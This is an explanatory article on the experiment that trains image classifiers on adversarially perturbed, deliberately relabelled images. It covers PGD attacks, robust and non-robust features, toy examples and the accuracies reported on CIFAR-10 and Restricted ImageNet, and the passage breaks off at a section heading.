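# Training on adversarially relabelled images that look mislabelled to humans

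## What is an adversarial example, and what question did the experiment ask?

Training on adversarially relabelled images is a machine learning experiment that investigates why image classifiers get adversarial examples wrong. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an existing classifier assigns it to a wrong class. A researcher makes these from ordinary photographs and labels each one with the wrong class. The researcher then trains a new classifier only on these images, which look mislabelled to people, and tests it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the experiment at MIT in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to find out whether the tiny changes contain any information about what real objects look like.

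### Classifiers and the two data sets

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed list. The classifiers here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Training uses labelled pictures and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the labelled class gets a low score. Training doesn't check whether a label makes sense, so a picture of a dog labelled "cat" changes the weights to raise the "cat" score, just as a picture of a cat would.

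Training accuracy is the share of training pictures on which the network's answer matches the label. A large network can reach nearly 100% by memorising those labels, so high training accuracy alone is weak evidence that it will do well on new pictures. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on pictures not used in training. The clean test set consists of the unperturbed test pictures with their correct labels.

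The 2019 experiments used two collections of images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes one of them, which has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 3,072 numbers. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so a classifier that gave every image the same answer would score 10%.

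Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into narrow classes. Ilyas and colleagues kept nine groups of these classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and dropped the rest, because networks that resist adversarial attack are difficult to train on the full collection and training them there takes a lot of computation. By the class ranges in the paper, 118 of the 203 underlying classes are dogs and only five are cats. Unless the groups are balanced, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right far more than one time in nine.

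### A dog classified as a cat

Someone who knows a trained network's weights can compute a faint pattern of coloured specks and add it to a photograph of a dog that the network classifies correctly. The altered photograph still looks like the same dog to people, but the network classifies it as a cat, often with high confidence. This altered photograph is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, carefully chosen perturbation intended to cause a wrong output.

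The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They perturbed a handful of unrelated photographs until AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, classified them all as ostriches. They also found that the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular network had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

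*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain how changes too small to see can add up to a different answer. Suppose a score is the sum of $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to each value stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the picture is, but the change to the score grows with $n$. In a CIFAR-10 image, moving every value by 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step an 8-bit file can record, changes the score as much as taking twelve pixel values of average weight from zero to full brightness. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same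 arithmetic to apply. This explains how small changes accumulate, but not whether the weights capture patterns that help tell real dogs from real cats.

### Measuring and finding the perturbation

A norm measures how small a perturbation is by turning the whole list of pixel changes into a single number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm allowed.

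Ilyas and colleagues limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. The same limit also lets an attacker change a single colour value of one pixel by half its range, if nothing else changes. The change is not necessarily more visible in Restricted ImageNet, despite the higher limit, because it can be spread over many more pixels.

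The attack itself usually runs by projected gradient descent, or PGD. In its targeted form the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, defines a targeted adversarial example as an image within $\varepsilon$ of the original that the classifier assigns to the chosen target class. To turn the dog into a "cat", the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient, which tells for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss for the label "cat". The attacker shifts all the values a little in the helpful direction. If the accumulated change now exceeds the budget, a projection pulls the image back to the nearest permitted one. Then the two moves repeat:

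$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k - \alpha\,\nabla_x L(x_k, t)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $t$ is the target class, $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. The procedure is like ordinary training, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

PGD is well regarded largely because of work by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were similar. From this they conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better.

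### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defence. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$ that raises the loss most. Training then solves the outer minimum by adjusting the weights $\theta$ so that even the attacked image gets its correct label $y$. In practice the two steps alternate, with new attacks computed at every update. A network trained this way is called a robust classifier.

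Ilyas and colleagues report that a network with standard training gets 95.25% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, and an adversarially trained one gets 90.83%. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, accuracy falls to 4.49% for the standard network and 82.48% for the adversarially trained one. With a budget of 0.5, it falls to 0% for the standard network and 70.90% for the adversarially trained one.

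Adversarial training and the relabelling experiment both train a network on perturbed images, but they label those images differently. In adversarial training, a perturbed image of a dog keeps the label "dog", so that the network learns to ignore the perturbation. In the relabelling experiment, the image is labelled "cat", and the perturbation is the only part of it related to that label.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

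The robust network loses more than four points of ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a toy problem in which such a loss is unavoidable, and this problem is the best introduction to the 2019 paper's vocabulary.

Every example in the toy problem has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and a list of measurements. One measurement is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The other $d$ measurements are noisy. Each comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that is a tiny distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. One noisy measurement alone is nearly useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign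 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. To be highly accurate, a classifier should use the average.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.06. This is small compared with the natural spread of 1, but it moves the centre of the average from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average is now wrong more than 99% of the time. The single strong measurement, at plus or minus 1, barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this problem, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

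Ilyas and colleagues generalise from this. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and work with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, for simplicity. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

In words: averaged over real images, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, with a correlation of at least $\rho$. A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

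$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The infimum represents an attacker who chooses, for each image, the permitted perturbation that harms this feature most. The feature is robust if it still points to the right class on average. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but its correlation with the class turns negative under attack.

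The toy problem has one of each. The strong measurement's correlation with the label falls from 0.90 to 0.84 after the worst shift of 0.06. The average is rescaled to variance one, and its correlation falls from about 0.95 to about −0.95 under the worst shift of the same size.

Whether a feature is useful depends on the images and their labels, and whether it is robust depends on the budget as well. Neither definition involves a neural network, so Ilyas and colleagues can treat adversarial vulnerability as partly a property of the data. Critics have attacked the definitions, and Nakkiran calls them vacuous. The definitions don't involve human eyesight either, but the shape of a dog survives a change of two brightness steps per pixel, so what people see in a picture is mostly robust.

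Standard training does not favor the features that people notice. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier adds up features with weights, and the loss falls whenever the weighted sum agrees better with the labels. Both ears and a faint texture that nobody would notice count according to how well they predict the label.

### Two hypotheses

It is easy to construct a toy problem that contains useful non-robust features, but whether photographs contain them has to be tested. Before 2019, many researchers leaned toward explanations of adversarial examples that didn't involve them, such as overfitting to a limited training set or the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Nakkiran describes the two possibilities as two worlds, a framing taken from the 2019 paper.

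In World 1, the perturbation that makes the network classify a dog image as a cat exploits a quirk of the trained network, which relies on some pattern unrelated to real cats. In World 2, the perturbation changes patterns that do help distinguish real cats from real dogs, but the changes are too faint for people to see.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) remark in *Discussion and Author Responses* that World 1 would be good news, because better networks that overfit less might be robust without further effort. In World 2, a network without such faults could still be vulnerable, because it would be using real evidence that an attacker can forge.

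Earlier evidence had not settled the question. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on separate images. In World 2, this happens because both networks learned the same faint but real patterns. But the networks might also share quirks because their designs and training are similar.

The two hypotheses predict different results when a network is trained on the perturbed, relabelled images. Here, the first classifier is the network used to compute the perturbations, and the new classifier is the one trained from scratch on the resulting images. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate World 1 with a simplified example in which the first classifier puts a large weight on some quantity $f(x)$ that is unrelated to the class of a natural image. An attacker can then get an image classified as "cat" by slightly increasing $f(x)$,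 or as "dog" by slightly decreasing it. The new classifier can learn this rule and fit its training labels well, but $f(x)$ is uninformative on clean photographs, so the new classifier should do no better than guessing on them. It could do worse if it learned from the visible content that dogs are "cats". In World 2, the perturbation toward "cat" adds something that real cats also have. A new classifier that learns to use it should recognise real cats in the clean test set, even though most of its training images with that label showed something else.

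Accuracy well above chance on clean images would be hard to explain in a pure World 1. Low accuracy would be less conclusive, because the perturbations might contain useful patterns that the new classifier missed by learning the much more conspicuous dogs instead. Both worlds could also be partly true, since some perturbations could exploit quirks while others change real features, even for the same network and photograph.

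## How are the relabelled training sets built?

To test the two hypotheses, Ilyas and colleagues started from an ordinary, correctly labelled training set and followed five steps:

1. Train the first classifier on the original images $x$ with their correct labels $y$.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each image.
3. Keep the first classifier's weights fixed and search, within the perturbation budget, for the version of the image that gives the lowest loss for $t$.
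4. Store that version with the label $t$ and discard the correct label.
5. Train the new classifier on the stored images, starting from random weights and using ordinary training.

The stored set has one perturbed image for every original, so the CIFAR-10 version has 50,000 images. The random starting weights in the last step matter because a copy of the first classifier would already recognise cats before training on the relabelled images. The new classifier doesn't receive the first classifier's scores either, so it can learn about cats only from the stored images and their labels.

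Both networks in the main experiments were ResNet-50s, a widely used 50-layer design. The learning rate and other training settings came from a search over several combinations. Engstrom and colleagues link to the finished CIFAR-10 sets, which are public, so other researchers can train on the same images without running the attack again.

### Perturbing one image

The third step is a minimisation problem:

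$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

Here $x'$ can be any image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the photograph $x$, and $L$ is the first classifier's loss. The solution is the permitted image that the first classifier assigns most confidently to the target class. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a network of this size, so Ilyas and colleagues approximated it with PGD.

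The attack took 100 steps for each image. Each step rescaled the gradient to a fixed length, so that the image always moved an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 before the projection. Without the rescaling, the steps would shrink as the attack succeeded, because the loss flattens out once the network is confident of the target. If the total change has reached a length of 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, for example, the projection multiplies every pixel change by 0.5/0.6, which makes the pattern fainter but keeps its shape.

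Five steps in a straight line use up the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and thirty use up the Restricted ImageNet budget of 3. In the many steps that remain, PGD can redistribute the change among the pixels to lower the loss further. It continues after the first classifier's prediction switches from "dog" to "cat". Stopping there would produce an image barely on the "cat" side, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe their finished images as strongly classified as the target.

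The pseudocode stores every image, even when the attack fails. Failures are probably rare on CIFAR-10, since attacks with the same budget reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0%. But those attacks only had to make the network predict any wrong class, and making it predict a particular class is harder.

### The budget in brightness levels

Spread evenly, the CIFAR-10 budget comes to 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels per value. The Restricted ImageNet figure depends on the network's input size. The MIT group's code library, robustness, resizes ImageNet test photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and crops them to the central 224 by 224. With three colours per pixel, each image has 150,528 values, so a budget of 3 allows $3/\sqrt{150528} \approx 0.0077$ per value, or 2.0 levels. Although the Restricted ImageNet budget is six times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget, it allows slightly less change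 per value.

These figures are averages, and PGD need not spread the change evenly. If it changed only a tenth of the values, each of those could change by $\sqrt{10}$ times as much, or about seven levels on CIFAR-10 and six on Restricted ImageNet.

### Two rules for choosing the target class

Ilyas and colleagues used two rules in the second step, and so built two kinds of training set. In the random-target set, $\hat{D}_{rand}$, each image gets a class drawn at random, with equal chances for all classes. In the deterministic-target set, $\hat{D}_{det}$, the target depends on the correct label:

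$$t = (y + 1) \bmod C$$

$C$ is the number of classes, which are numbered from 0. The rule gives every image the label of the next class, and "mod" sends the last class back to the first. The documentation of the `robustness` library lists the CIFAR-10 classes alphabetically, which makes "airplane" number 0, "dog" 5, "frog" 6 and "truck" 9. The rule therefore relabels every dog as "frog" and every truck as "airplane".

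For the random-target set, each photograph gets a randomly drawn target label. If the label drawn for a photograph of a dog is "cat", PGD alters the photograph over 100 steps to lower the first classifier's loss for "cat", and the altered photograph goes into the set with the label "cat". The label drawn for the next dog photograph may be "ship". For the deterministic-target set, every dog photograph is instead altered toward "frog" and labelled "frog". All the images labelled "frog" in that set show dogs, and the images that show frogs are labelled "horse".

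| Visible object | Label in the random-target set (one possible draw) | Label in the deterministic-target set |
|---|---|---|
| First dog | cat | frog |
| Second dog | ship | frog |
| Third dog | dog | frog |
| Frog | deer | horse |
| Truck | bird | airplane |

The third dog in the table keeps its true label because the pseudocode draws labels from all the classes, including the correct one. This should happen to about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and to about one in nine on Restricted ImageNet. PGD then pushes a dog toward "dog", and the result still looks correctly labelled to a human. So only about 90% of the random-target set is mislabelled. These correct labels don't help a network that relies on visible objects, because a dog is equally likely to get any label.

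Some later researchers exclude the correct class when drawing target labels. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) study the same procedure, which later papers also call perturbation learning. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, they drew each target from the nine wrong classes. Every label is then wrong, but the visible object becomes slightly informative about the label, since a dog is never labelled "dog". A network that learned only to rule out the visible class would score below chance on clean images, because it would avoid the right answer.

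In the deterministic-target set, the visible object perfectly predicts the training label, but this association gives the wrong label for every clean image, so the two sets test different things. The rules can also produce different label frequencies. Random draws make all labels about equally common, whatever the mix of photographs. The deterministic rule gives each label the original frequency of the class before it. If most of the Restricted ImageNet photographs show dogs, most of the training images are labelled "cat", the class after "dog" in the library's order.

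### Do the images look unchanged to people?

A perturbed image labelled "cat" looks mislabelled if a viewer still sees a dog in it. The viewer may be unable to tell the image from its original, or may notice some faint speckle.

Ilyas and colleagues rely on the small perturbation budgets and on sample images to support their claim that the perturbed images look like the originals. A figure in their appendix shows randomly selected originals above their perturbed versions. The longer version of the paper calls the perturbed images "nearly indistinguishable" from the originals, while the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, leaves out "nearly". Ilyas and colleagues also state that people still recognise the original class, but they report no test with human viewers.

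The closest such test came four years later, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). It used the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-50 networks and $\ell_2$ perturbations with budgets up to 30, ten times the 2019 limit. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of the nine classes. Perturbations from a standard network hardly affected their answers, and those aimed at a particular class did not make people choose that class more often.

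The test could detect an effect, because perturbations from a robust classifier changed people's answers greatly. At a budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When those perturbations were aimed at a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The first classifier in the main 2019 experiments was a standard network, so Gaziv and colleagues' results are good evidence that people would still see the original animals in the relabelled Restricted ImageNet images. They are weaker evidence for CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32 pictures are much coarser.

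People are slightly sensitive to perturbations from standard attacks, though. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, one copy had a perturbation toward a class other than the photograph's own, such as "cat". The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its size but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, participants chose the one with the unflipped perturbation slightly more often than chance.

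The limit on the change to each value ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and the preference grew with the limit. The low end is close to the 2019 experiment, since changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by two levels gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.04. But picking the more catlike of two nearly identical pictures is very different from seeing a cat, and Veerabadran and colleagues describe the original class as the predominant signal in the image. The new labels would still look wrong to people, but claiming that the perturbations have no effect on human perception would be too strong.

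### Adversarial training and noisy labels

Adversarial training differs from the relabelling experiment both in its labels and in how it uses the attack. In the relabelling experiment, the attack runs once per image on a finished network, and a second network is then trained on the results. Adversarial training runs the attack repeatedly on the network that is still learning. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each attack during adversarial training, compared with 100 for each relabelled image.

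In adversarial training, the attack can aim for any wrong class, whereas the relabelling attack aims for one chosen class. The relabelling procedure does not train the new classifier to resist attacks and, if anything, rewards it for responding to small perturbations.

Training on the relabelled sets differs from training with noisy labels, where some of the labels in an ordinary training set are wrong (20%, in Kumano and colleagues' example) and the aim is an accurate network despite the errors. If those errors are random and the classes are equally common, most pictures labelled "cat" still show cats, and a network can learn from this majority. The relabelled sets have no correctly labelled majority. In the random-target set for CIFAR-10, only about a tenth of the images labelled "cat" show cats, the same share as dogs or ships. In the deterministic-target set, all the images labelled "cat"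 show birds. A classifier trained on randomly labelled images without the perturbations could memorise its training set but should score about 10% on the clean test set.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) built a completely mislabelled training set from unperturbed photographs. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, replaced all 50,000 labels with the network's predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images that it had got wrong. These labels aren't random, because they still depend on the visible content. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a horse labelled "frog" because the network associates green backgrounds with frogs. Ilyas and colleagues instead chose each label first, at random or by a fixed rule, and then changed the picture to match it.

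## What do random and deterministic targets each test?

Random targets test whether the perturbations carry usable information about real classes, because a network can't predict the new labels from the visible objects. With deterministic targets it can, so they test whether the network will use the information in the perturbations even when the objects, which are much more visible, also predict its training labels.

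### The intended correlations

Ilyas and colleagues express both aims through the correlation that defines a useful feature. With two classes and $t = \pm 1$ as the new label, the aim for the random-target set is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_{rand}}[\,t \cdot f(x)\,] \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on the original data} \\ \simeq 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A robust feature such as the outline of a dog falls under the second line. It has a high value on every photograph of a dog, but half of those photographs are labelled +1 and half −1, so the products cancel.

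For the deterministic-target set the aim is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_{det}}[\,t \cdot f(x)\,] \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on the original data} \\ < 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on the original data} \\ \in \mathbb{R} & \text{if } f \text{ is not useful on the original data.} \end{cases}$$

Here the outline of a dog always comes with the label of another class, so it correlates negatively with the label "dog" in the new dataset. A network can use a negative correlation as easily as a positive one, by giving the feature a negative weight. That weight lowers the training loss but counts against the correct class on every clean image.

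The argument for the first line is the same in both cases. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, so the robust features still point to the original class. Yet the first classifier now confidently assigns the image to $t$. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features must now point to $t$.

This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the attack may also have worked through World 1 quirks. The last line of the formula for the deterministic-target set covers this possibility, but the "otherwise" in the formula for the random-target set leaves it out. The omission matters little for the experiment, because such quirks cannot by themselves raise accuracy on the clean test set. Ilyas and colleagues also present both formulas as goals that their procedure only approximates.

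### A two-feature example

An example with two numbers per image shows what the formulas imply and where they stop short of a guarantee. Let the correct label $y$ be +1 or −1, equally often, and let

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = 0.1\,y.$$

Every clean image of class +1 is then the point (1, 0.1), and every clean image of class −1 is (−1, −0.1). Either number alone identifies the class. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, an attacker can lower $x_1$ from 1 only to 0.8, so $x_1$ is robust. The same budget is enough to lower $x_2$ from 0.1 to −0.1, so $x_2$ is non-robust.

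Suppose the first classifier computes $x_1 + 20x_2$ and returns the sign. On the clean point (1, 0.1) the score is 3, of which $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes 2. To push this point toward −1 as efficiently as possible, the attacker moves both numbers down in proportion to their weights, 1 and 20. The vector (1, 20) has length $\sqrt{401} \approx 20.02$, so a move of length 0.2 gives

$$(1,\ 0.1) - \frac{0.2}{20.02}\,(1,\ 20) \approx (0.99,\ -0.0998).$$

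The new score is about −1.0, and the first classifier returns −1. The robust number has barely changed, while the non-robust one has almost exactly reversed. This point corresponds to the photograph that still shows a dog but is labelled "cat".

For any original class $y$ and target $t$, the stored point is

$$x_{adv} \approx y\,(1,\ 0.1) + t\,(0.01,\ 0.20).$$

The first term is the original image and the second is the perturbation.

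The new classifier can be very simple. Let it multiply each training input by its label, average the results, and use that average as its weights. For a linear classifier with the common logistic loss, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights goes in the same direction. Multiplying the stored point by $t$ gives

$$t\,x_{adv} \approx ty\,(1,\ 0.1) + (0.01,\ 0.20),$$

so the rule for choosing targets affects the result only through the product $ty$, which is +1 when the new label happens to be correct and −1 when it is wrong.

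### Random targets and the simplest case of leakage

With random targets, $ty$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the first term averages to zero, which leaves weights of about (0.01, 0.20). These weights give the clean point (1, 0.1) a score of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 and the clean point (−1, −0.1) a score of −0.03, so the new classifier gets every clean point right even though half of its training labels were wrong.

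The random draw has to include the correct class for this to work. With two classes, excluding it would leave a single possible target and make the random-target set the same as the deterministic one. Kumano and colleagues excluded the correct class, but with ten classes this has a much weaker effect of the same kind.

The small positive weight on $x_1$ is the simplest case of robust feature leakage. Random labels on unperturbed points would have given $x_1$ an average weight of zero. The attack moved $x_1$ by 0.01 toward the target each time, which made the average weight positive. Because $x_1$ is ten times as large as $x_2$ on clean points, this small weight contributes a third of the clean score.

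Engstrom and colleagues describe an even simpler case, with an attack budget of 0.1 and a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust, but assigning new labels at random leaves it uncorrelated with them. The attack then adds a correlation of up to 0.1. A classifier that gives the feature any positive weight will classify every clean cat and dog correctly, even though the data contain no non-robust feature.

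Leakage can even produce success in World 1, where the attack exploits only a quirk. Suppose $x_2$ in the two-number example is 0 on every clean image, so it carries no information about the class. The first classifier still gets all clean points right using $x_1$, and the attack still fools it by moving $x_2$. Averaging over the random-target set again gives weights of (0.01, 0.20). The second weight has no effect on clean points, but the first still produces the right sign, so accuracy is 100%.

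That perfect score depends on the example having no noise. In photographs, natural variation could easily mask such a small weight, so how much leakage contributes has to be measured. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy on the random-target set.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used only random targets and reasoned that any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features alone. This claim is stronger than that of Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who allow that robust features may correlate slightly with the new label after the attack. The random-target experiment shows that a network can learn real classes from perturbations on images that people would call mislabelled, but it does not by itself show that everything the network learned was non-robust.

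### Deterministic targets

With two classes, the deterministic rule always picks the wrong one, so $ty$ is −1 for every image. The average is now

$$-(1,\ 0.1) + (0.01,\ 0.20) = (-0.99,\ 0.10).$$

These weights fit the whole training set, but the new classifier gets every clean point wrong. On the clean point (1, 0.1), for example, the score is −0.99 + 0.01 = −0.98, so the classifier returns −1 instead of +1.

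More training of the same kind would not help. The product $t\,x_{adv}$ is the same vector for every image in this set, so when gradient descent starts from zero, each further step lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction.

Leakage is still present, since the weight on $x_1$ is −0.99 and would have been −1 without the attack. But even an attacker who used the whole budget on $x_1$ could raise that weight only to −0.8. The robust feature therefore still points to the wrong class, and leakage can only weaken that link slightly. Engstrom and colleagues say this was one of the main reasons for designing the deterministic-target set.

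The averaging rule is only one way to fit these labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, point out that both robust and non-robust features are available for learning in this set, and a network can combine them in many proportions. Some combinations that fit the training labels perfectly also work on clean images, and others fail completely:

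| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Training points correct | Score on the clean point (1, 0.1) | Clean points correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 and 0.10 (the average) | all | −0.98 | none |
| −1 and 5 | all | −0.5 | none |
| −1 and 20 | all | +1 | all |
| 1 and 20 (the first classifier) | all | +3 | all |

The weights (−1, 20) classify clean points correctly even though the visible content counts toward the wrong class. On a clean point, $x_1$ contributes −1 to the score and $x_2$ contributes +2, so the non-robust feature outweighs the robust one. With (−1, 5), $x_2$ contributes only +0.5 and the point is misclassified. The result changes when the weight on $x_2$ crosses 10. Training accuracy is the same above and below that threshold, because both features support the same label on the training points.

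### A preference between two signals

Training on the deterministic-target set therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy, even when a perfectly useful non-robust feature exists. Accuracy depends on how much weight the trained network gives to each of the two available signals.

The arbitrary choice of units can decide whether the averaging rule classifies clean images correctly. If we multiply $x_2$ by ten in the same deterministic-target set after the attack, both numbers are +1 or −1 on clean images, and the information in the data is unchanged. The averaging rule now gives weights of about (−0.990, 0.998), and a clean image of class +1 scores +0.0075. The rule therefore classifies every clean point correctly, but only narrowly. With an attack budget of 0.19 instead of 0.20, it would have classified every clean point incorrectly.

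*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses similarly designed synthetic data, with an amplitude of 6.0 for robust features and 0.2 for the more numerous non-robust ones, and notes that models can be sensitive to this ratio. Photographs have no such preset amplitudes, and a deep network's architecture, starting weights and training settings probably all affect the balance between the two kinds of feature.

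The theory of perturbation learning has the same difficulty. Kumano and colleagues prove that, for a simple network and under certain conditions, training with random labels gives the right decisions on most inputs. Their proof relies on the effects of the visible content largely cancelling out. These effects don't cancel when every label is flipped, and for that case they add the assumption that a classifier with standard training relies only on non-robust features. They cite experiments in support of this, but they are still assuming much of the preference that the deterministic-target experiment is meant to reveal.

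The example also shows why low accuracy would be inconclusive: the averaging rule gave the non-robust feature a positive weight of 0.10, yet it got every clean point wrong. High accuracy on this set is much stronger evidence, because the non-robust signal must then have outweighed a visible one pointing the other way. Engstrom and colleagues argue on these grounds that the perturbations contain more than a faint trace of useful features, since with only a faint trace the network should still have relied mostly on the visible objects.

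The deterministic-target set also handles the quirk version of the example better than random targets do. With $x_2$ at 0 on all clean images, averaging over the set gives (−0.99, 0.20), which misclassifies every clean point. Only a positive weight on $x_1$ could classify them correctly, and every training step lowers that weight. The first classifier's weights would still fit the training set and work on clean images, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them.

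This version matters because the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also admits mixtures of robust and useless features. The sum $x_1 + 20x_2$ qualifies, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust part and all of its fragility from the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network that relied on such mixtures in the deterministic-target set would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the clean test set, as happens in the example with the averaging rule.

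One can measure the preference by scoring the new classifier twice on the clean test photographs, once against the correct labels and once against labels shifted by the rule that built the training set. A clean photograph of a dog has the correct label "dog" and the shifted label "frog". A network that relies on the visible content will tend to predict "frog", while one that relies on the non-robust features will tend to predict "dog". No prediction can match both labels, so the two scores add up to at most 100%, and with ten classes many predictions may match neither. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 network scored 43.7% with the correct labels and 16.2% with the shifted ones.

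Engstrom and colleagues take this as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones "in natural settings". The photographs are natural, but the attack created the conflict between the two kinds of feature. In an ordinary training set, a dog's outline and its faint textures both go with the label "dog", so a network can use both without favouring either. The two scores measure which signal had more influence on one network after an attack of a particular strength had made them indicate different labels.

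## How well do the new classifiers score on clean images?

On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers score well above chance with both random and deterministic targets. On Restricted ImageNet, the random-target score is also clearly above chance, but the deterministic-target score is harder to judge because most of the test images probably show dogs. The table gives the accuracies on clean test images that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019, plus a last row for comparison.

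| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| No training: always name the most common class | 10.0% | 58.1% |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error at these accuracies is about one percentage point either way. A lucky draw of test images therefore can't explain scores of 63.3% or 43.7%. But the paper reports only one score for each training set, with no spread over repeated runs, so the effect of different random starting weights is unknown.

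On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier trained on the random-target set was much less accurate than the one with ordinary training (63.3% versus 95.3%). With deterministic targets, accuracy was another 20 points lower. This fits the expectation that the visible objects, which now predict the wrong class, cause some wrong answers. But the two networks also had different training settings, which may account for part of the gap.

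With deterministic targets, a network that learned only the visible objects would score close to 0% on clean images. The 43.7% score is 34 points above the 10% expected from guessing, but the score near 0% is the more natural comparison.

### The baseline for Restricted ImageNet

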